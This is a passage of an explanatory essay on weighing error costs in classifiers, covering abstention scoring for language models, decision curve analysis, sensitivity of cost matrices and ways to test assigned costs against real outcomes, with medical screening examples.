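| n = 0 | 1 − q | 1 − q − ln(1 − q) |

A wrong label given with 90% confidence costs 1.81 if n = 1 and 2.40 if n = 0. At 99.9% confidence, the costs rise to 2.00 and 6.91. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. The choice matters because equal weights give only 1% of the total to users who think an error is more than a hundred times as bad as a referral.

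In their tests, the value of n could change which classifier scored better. The table compares two image classifiers, with scores scaled so that a system using only the class frequencies would get 1.

| Classifier | Error rate (scaled) | n = 1 | n = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 0.082 | 0.141 | 0.237 |
| VGG19 | 0.068 | 0.127 | 0.312 |

VGG19 makes fewer mistakes but is overconfident, and the score at n = 0 penalises overconfidence heavily. Recalibrating its probabilities reduced that score to 0.180 and left its error rate almost unchanged. The area under the risk-coverage curve, a popular older measure, misses this kind of improvement. It depends only on how the system ranks cases by confidence, so it stays the same if every confidence is too high but the ranking is right.

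The designer sets the costs of confusing one label with another in the ECUAS scores, and in the experiments they are all 1. Scoring a skin classifier that way would still treat a missed melanoma as no worse than a needless biopsy. If the decisions are already fixed, averaging the total cost over many possible matrices adds nothing, because the result equals the total under the average matrix. Averaging over referral costs is informative because users with different referral costs make different decisions from the same probabilities.

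### Wrong-answer penalties for language models

A similar choice arises whenever a language model can either answer a question or reply "I don't know". Most tests of these models reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", answering gives a higher expected score even when the answer has only a 1% chance of being right.

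They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is above t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, which would put the threshold at 67%.) This is the two-class rule again, with a false statement as the false positive and a withheld correct answer as the false negative.

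Multiplying all the scores by 1 − t changes no decision. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses these scaled scores, where at a threshold of 85% a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. According to the paper, such a rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that a model knows its own chance of being right.

Models do not reliably follow these rules. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering even when the stated penalty was far larger than the possible reward. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on 1,000 short questions. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, which implies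 a higher cost for wrong answers, changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They scored 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, so not knowing their own accuracy cannot be the only problem. Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues later found that four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. All four still scored below zero at thresholds of 75% and 90%, so they would have done better by never answering.

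One remedy is to train a model to follow any threshold it is given. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) attempts this. It notes that earlier training methods left the rate of false answers largely unchanged across thresholds. A model that Moon trained to follow two thresholds did not consistently follow others. A version trained on four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose, but still failed a test he had set in advance.

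Alternatively, the model can report a probability and a separate program can compare it with the threshold, as a hospital can do with a classifier. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models for this, using a reward averaged over many thresholds. If all thresholds count equally, the reward is 1 minus the ECUAS score for n = 1, so the same formula can be used to train and test such a system.

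A separate program never abstains less when the threshold rises, but it still needs calibrated probabilities. In Moon's study, this method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 50% when he calibrated it on the test questions. When he calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, it did worse than the instruction at a threshold of 75%.

Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds, which are good enough for testing whether a model can follow a given threshold. A service that answers real questions needs different thresholds for different subjects. With a single threshold of 90%, a model may state a drug dose that it is 91% sure of, but must withhold a film's release date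 that it is 85% sure of.

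## Testing a cost matrix against real consequences

Referrals and cautious decision rules limit the damage from wrong costs, but they do not show a designer whether her costs are wrong. The table lists five ways to find out, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources, only the matrix and its author.

| Test | What the designer does | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Checks the basic conditions and goes through sample decisions with the author | The author accepts what the numbers imply |
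| Sensitivity | Changes each entry and recalculates the decisions | Likely mistakes in the entries would do little harm |
| Prediction | Compares the matrix with choices the author has not yet made | The numbers describe the author's judgement |
| Outcomes | Compares each entry with the harm the error caused | The numbers match the harm that people can measure |
| Trial | Runs the system under two matrices | How the results differ in practice |

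### Coherence

Elkan's conditions rule out mistakes such as giving an error a lower cost than the correct label, but a matrix can meet them and still contain absurd values. The reversed CS-AF matrix treats melanoma as the least severe skin disease, yet it meets the conditions because every error still costs more than every correct label.

Whoever sets the values in a matrix is more likely to notice a bad one by looking at the decisions it leads to than by reading the table. The lesion matrix from the first section leads to the label "basal cell carcinoma" for a lesion with an 80% chance of being a mole. A dermatologist who rejects that label may think that an entry is wrong. She may also want to take a biopsy first, in which case the matrix needs a new row for biopsy rather than a different value in an existing row.

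Lombardo and colleagues suggest asking people to rank a few very simple programs. In their example, 50 of 1,000 cases are positive. Somebody considers 50 misses worse than 570 false alarms, so a miss must be more than 11.4 times as bad as a false alarm. The same person considers 950 false alarms worse than 570 false alarms and 30 misses together, so the ratio must be below 12.7. That range is too narrow to take literally, because anyone with a ratio near 12 would find both comparisons almost tied. The ranking still works as a check. Someone who has set the ratio at 20 but gives these answers has contradicted herself, and should reconsider either the ratio or the answers.

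### Which entries matter

For the lesion in the first section, the rule selected B when c(B,M), the cost of calling a melanoma a basal cell carcinoma, was 20. M is the better label if c(B,M) is above 22. If the true cost is 30, using 20 causes a regret of 0.4 on that lesion.

The same calculation works for a whole test set. Let k_i be the label that the matrix in use selects for case i, and k_i* the label that the true matrix c* would select. Over n cases,

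average regret = (1/n) · Σ_i [E*(k_i) − E*(k_i*)],

where E*(k) is the expected cost of label k for that case under the true matrix. Nobody knows c*, so the designer tries plausible values for one entry at a time. If the probabilities are doubtful, she can use the true labels in the test set and average the costs of the errors that occur. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) defines expected cost this way, and notes that NIST, the US standards agency, uses it in its regular evaluations of programs that recognise speakers and languages.

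Here is an invented test set of 1,000 lesions, with the labels that the original matrix selects:

| Number of lesions | P(melanoma) | P(basal cell carcinoma) | P(mole) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | Mole |
| 150 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.88 | Mole |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | Basal cell carcinoma |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Melanoma |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Melanoma |

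The next table gives the total regret if the true value of one entry is half or twice the value in the matrix.

| Error | Cost used | Regret if the truth is half | Regret if the truth is double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma labelled mole | 100 | 0 | 294 |
| Mole labelled melanoma | 4 | 231 | 35 |
| Mole labelled basal cell carcinoma | 3 | 192 | 115 |
| Basal cell carcinoma labelled mole | 10 | 0 | 144 |
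| Melanoma labelled basal cell carcinoma | 20 | 49 | 45 |
| Basal cell carcinoma labelled melanoma | 2 | 3 | 35 |

The entry that decided the single lesion, c(B,M), ranks fifth out of six. The cost of calling a melanoma a mole hardly mattered for that lesion, but here it can cause the most regret, because there is a group of 150 lesions for which "mole" has an expected cost of 3.00 and "basal cell carcinoma" 3.04. If a missed melanoma really costs 200, all 150 have the wrong label. The designer should therefore find out whether a missed melanoma could be much worse than 100, and what it costs to treat a mole as a melanoma. She can leave the last entry as a guess.

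Halving and doubling each entry treats them all as equally uncertain, which they seldom are. In the screening surveys, estimates of how many false positives are worth accepting to avoid one missed cancer ranged from 11 to 4,250, so that entry should be tested over a far wider range than the price of a biopsy. Errors in two entries can also do more harm together than either does alone. With 1,000 classes, the designer can vary the few numbers in the rule that generated the matrix instead of each entry.

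Some evidence suggests that a rough matrix is good enough for comparing classifiers. In *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?*, Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022) drew random two-class matrices and random pairs of classifiers, then added errors to the matrices. On a scale where the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 led them to pick the wrong classifier in 4% of pairs, compared with 8.7% when they chose by accuracy.

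This is less reassuring when one error is far worse than the other. If a miss costs 1 and a false alarm costs 0.01, misjudging the false alarm's cost by 0.1 can raise it to 0.11 and cut the cost ratio from 100 to about 9. Matrices that lopsided are common in medicine, though rare among randomly drawn ones.

### Net benefit and decision curves

With two classes, a designer can test every cost ratio at once. Vickers and Elkin introduced the usual method for medical tests in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). For a threshold t and n patients,

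net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) · t / (1 − t).

The factor t / (1 − t) is the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative. Multiplying the number of false positives by this factor gives the equivalent number of missed cases, which the formula subtracts from the cases found.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses the example of men who may need a prostate biopsy. Among 1,000 men, 100 have a dangerous cancer. A test finds 40 of these cancers and raises false alarms for 90 of the other 900 men. At a threshold of 10%, nine false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer, so the net benefit is 40 − 90/9 = 30 cancers per 1,000 men, which is as good as finding 30 cancers with no needless biopsies.

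| Threshold | Cost ratio | Use the test | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 35 | 53 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 17.5 | −125 | 0 |
| 40% | 1.5 | −20 | −500 | 0 |

A decision curve plots these numbers against the threshold. The test is the best of the three policies at thresholds between 6.9% and 30.8%, or cost ratios between 13.5 and 2.25. A doctor who puts the ratio at 4 and one who puts it at 12 can therefore both use the test without settling their disagreement. For a doctor who puts it at 19, biopsying everyone is the better policy.

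For a program that gives probabilities, the curve also shows poor calibration. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every predicted risk by ten. The program would still rank patients just as well, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and might decline a biopsy he needed.

### Misreading the peak

A decision curve can show that a classifier is useful across a range of thresholds, but not which threshold is right. Vickers and colleagues call the belief that it can identify the right threshold a "frequent and fundamental misunderstanding". Someone has to choose the range first, by judging the two harms, before the curve can show whether the classifier helps within it. Vickers and colleagues stop their curve at 20% because they think nobody should demand a higher risk than that before accepting a biopsy.

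*Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026) still makes this mistake. It evaluates a program that looks for bowel cancer that has spread to the liver, reports that net benefit peaked at a threshold of about 50%, and infers that the program offers the greatest clinical advantage there. Using a 50% threshold means treating a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm, and the peak in net benefit does not justify that.

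The prostate example shows why a peak can't be used to judge harm. Below a threshold of 10%, the best alternative to the test is to biopsy everyone, and the test's lead over that policy grows as the threshold rises. Above 10%, the best alternative is to biopsy nobody, and the lead shrinks as the threshold rises. The lead is therefore largest at 10%, which is the share of men with cancer. Any fixed test that is better than guessing has its largest lead at the share of positive cases, whatever the disease and however harmful it is to miss.

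Researchers who centre the range on that share therefore choose the region where their program looks best. *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* did this with a group in which 67.5% of people had cognitive impairment, and drew its curves for thresholds within 20 percentage points of that figure. As the threshold rises across this range, the implied cost of a missed case falls from 1.1 to 0.14 times that of a false alarm. Over most of the range, a missed case counts as less serious than a false alarm, which is a strange assumption for screening.

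### Averaging over a plausible range

When the curves of two classifiers cross, neither is best at every threshold, and somebody has to decide how much each threshold counts. Flores and colleagues address this in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They scale the costs so that a false positive costs t and a false negative 1 − t, and write R for the average cost per case. Then

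net benefit = share of positive cases − R / (1 − t).

In the prostate example at a 10% threshold, R is 0.1 × 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.063, so the net benefit is 0.10 − 0.063/0.9 = 0.03, or 30 per 1,000, as before. At any one threshold, the classifier with the higher net benefit therefore has the lower cost.

Flores and colleagues recommend averaging R rather than net benefit over several thresholds, because net benefit fixes the value of a detected case, and patients may differ over what treatment is worth. The equally weighted average of R over all thresholds from 0 to 100% is proportional to the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Most of those thresholds are implausible for any given task, so Flores and colleagues average only over a range that experts consider plausible.

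The range of cost ratios considered can change which classifier is best. Doctors offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer, but guidelines have set the risk threshold at 1.66%, 2% or 3%, which implies cost ratios between 59 and 32. Flores and colleagues compared four programs that predict this risk. One of them, adjusted during training for a 2% threshold, had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the other three, but its average cost between 1.66% and 3% was 18% lower than theirs. Averaging cost over the range is a sensible way to choose a program while the guidelines disagree, but it doesn't show which guideline is right.

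Lombardo and colleagues simulated how much money a company loses by choosing a classifier with the wrong measure. They used four combinations of class sizes and cost ratios. Choosing by the F-measure lost up to 3,916 units of money compared with the best available classifier, and choosing by accuracy lost up to 591. Their own measure, weighted accuracy, never lost more than 7. It is ordinary accuracy with each case counted in proportion to the cost of getting it wrong:

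(FN · true positives + FP · true negatives) / (FN · all positives + FP · all negatives),

where FN and FP are the costs of a miss and a false alarm. However, the simulation scored every measure with costs that the researchers had assumed, and weighted accuracy used the averages of those same costs. The result shows that correct costs are worth using, but a company that put a wrong ratio into the formula would not notice.

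Most researchers do not test a cost matrix against real consequences. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on two-class tasks reported accuracy, which gives both kinds of error the same cost.

### Decision curves for more than two classes

Quintana, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models*, extend net benefit to several classes by splitting the task into two-class questions. Their models classify patients with diarrhoea in Bangladesh as having no, some or severe dehydration. The researchers considered thresholds of 5% to 15% reasonable for deciding whether dehydration is severe, which calls for intravenous fluids in hospital. They considered higher thresholds, 60% to 80%, reasonable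 for deciding whether a patient is dehydrated at all, because missing a mild case does less harm and needless treatment uses up scarce resources.

The researchers divided each net benefit by the share of patients who have the condition, so that a perfect program scores 1, and averaged the results over the thresholds. They then took a weighted average of the two scores, giving severe dehydration about twice as much weight. The program for patients over five achieved between 47% and 64% of the maximum, depending on which thresholds counted most, and the one for younger children achieved between 38% and 52%. Both did better than the World Health Organization's guidelines with all the weights the researchers used, and no weighting could have reversed the result because both programs were ahead on both questions.

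Two thresholds and a weight are three numbers, while a full cost matrix for three classes needs five. Using only three means assuming that harms add up, so sending a severe case home untreated does as much harm as treating a severe case as mild and leaving a mild case untreated combined. That may be roughly true for dehydration, but it would be a poor assumption where the largest mistake is disastrous and the smaller ones are minor.

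Dividing by the share of patients also distorts the weights. Suppose severe dehydration is a tenth as common as dehydration of any kind. A weight of two to one then makes finding a severe case 20 times as valuable as finding a dehydrated patient, although Quintana and colleagues describe it as twice as valuable. Costs based on class sizes have the same problem.

Other researchers draw one curve per class. *EMMA-STRAT* sorts cancers of the womb lining into four molecular types and gives each its own range of thresholds, such as 5% to 30% for one type and 15% to 60% for another. Each curve compares one type with the rest combined, so a missed tumour counts the same whichever wrong type it is given. A designer who cares which wrong label a tumour gets learns more from calculating regret on a test set.

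### Predicting choices the author has not made

In a coherence check, the author sees the matrix's decision and says whether she agrees, so it is easy to go along with a plausible answer. In a prediction test, she labels new cases or chooses between new classifiers without seeing the matrix's answer, and the designer counts how often the matrix leads to the same choice.

Easy choices can inflate the score, as may have happened in Ali and colleagues' breast-cancer study. To tell a cost ratio of 7 from one of 31, a designer should offer trades that lie between them, such as ten fewer missed cancers for 150 more false alarms. A person whose ratio is 7 would refuse this trade, and one whose ratio is 31 would accept it. Random guessing would get 15 or more of 20 such pairs right only about 2% of the time. For a larger matrix, the designer can pick cases whose label depends on the entries with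 the most regret.

A cost matrix that perfectly predicts the author's choices could still be wrong, because her choices may be based on mistaken beliefs, like those of the doctor who overestimated her patients' risks. People may also choose differently outside a survey. The choices in Dennison and colleagues' study poorly predicted actual attendance at screening.

### Comparing assigned costs with real ones

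Once the system is running, the designer can compare each entry with what the error has cost. For a prediction k and a true class y, the realised cost is

average loss when the system predicted k and the truth was y − average loss when it correctly predicted y.

The subtraction is necessary because some patients die of melanoma even after a correct diagnosis. Only the ratios between these differences have to match those in the matrix. If a company assigns a cost of 10 to a miss and 1 to a false alarm, then finds that a miss costs it $400 and a false alarm $80, the true ratio is 5 and its threshold should rise from 9% to 17%.

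This would be the most direct test of human judgement about costs, yet the papers on PhysioNet's reward matrix, the dermatologists' reward table and the Maputo road classifier report no such comparison. Nor do Lombardo and colleagues, whose total costs are based on assumptions. This may be partly because the data are so hard to get.

Organisations see outcomes only for some of their decisions. A bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A clinic may never hear of a melanoma in a patient it sent home, and the patients who do return are probably those whose lesions grew. The bank can estimate how many refused applicants would repay by approving a few at random. With the costs in the German credit matrix, approving 100 people who each have a 30% risk of default would lose the bank about 80 times the profit on one good loan. A clinic could remove a random sample of harmless-looking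 lesions, but this would scar people who almost certainly did not need the operation.

Serious errors are also too rare to measure well. Suppose one missed melanoma in ten leads to a death, and the clinic counts only deaths. To estimate the average harm per missed melanoma to within 20%, with 95% confidence, the clinic would need about 860 missed melanomas. If it misses one melanoma in every 1,000 lesions, it would have to follow up 860,000 lesions. A classifier with 1,000 classes will never make most of its possible errors.

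The harm from a missed melanoma can take years to appear, and by then the clinic may have a new classifier and better drugs. The clinic could use an earlier sign, such as the tumour's thickness when it is found, but then it has to estimate how thickness relates to death. *Elaboration on Two Points*, a comment on an essay by the statistician David Hand, repeats his point that error costs change unpredictably in practice. One reason is that thieves and doctors adapt to the system, so a designer who compares last year's losses with this year's matrix may be comparing two different situations.

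Complaints arrive sooner than deaths, but their number depends on who complains as well as on who is harmed. Google learned about the gorilla label because one software developer posted a screenshot. Other people may have seen a similar folder and deleted the app without complaining. Some errors leave nothing to count. Kang and Mussmann point out, for example, that nobody records the cost of misjudging a borderline comment.

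### Running the system under two matrices

Dyrland and colleagues describe a fictional factory manager who distrusts his developers' favourite measures. Two classifiers sort electronic components by how long they will last. One is right 75% of the time and the other 62%, so the developers recommend the first. The manager installs both on identical production lines, and the more accurate one loses 3.50 per component while the other earns 3.50. This is mainly because putting a short-lived component into a device that needs a durable one costs 335, and the more accurate classifier does this slightly more often. The manager could have calculated these results in advance from the two confusion matrices if somebody had written down the gains and losses.

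To compare two cost matrices, the designer runs one classifier with both. Cases that get the same decision under both matrices just add noise, so she should randomise only those where the decisions differ. For Ana and Ben, these are the cases with probabilities between 9% and 50%.

Even so, a trial can need an enormous number of patients. Suppose that certain lesions would be removed under a cautious matrix and left under a relaxed one, and that one in 1,000 of these patients die with removal and two in 1,000 without. A trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the two matrices lead to different decisions for one lesion in 20, clinics would have to examine 940,000 lesions to find those 47,000 patients. Trials are much more practical for frequent errors with quick effects, such as wrongly refused card payments.

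Dyrland and colleagues add that a trial may be unethical if one version could cause more deaths. A clinic can still run the second matrix in the background without acting on it, count the patients whose treatment would change, and ask doctors and patients to review some of those cases. This doesn't measure outcomes under the second matrix, but it shows how much the choice of matrix could matter.

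A trial also needs a measure of success that comes from neither matrix. Each version of CS-AF came out best when scored with its own matrix, so the clinic should record deaths, operations and distress separately. In a two-class task, the matrix with the lower threshold always produces at least as many false alarms as the other and at most as many misses, so each matrix will usually do better on one type of error. In the example, the cautious matrix prevents one death for every 1,000 lesions removed. The trial can establish that figure, but the clinic has to decide whether preventing a death is worth 1,000 operations.
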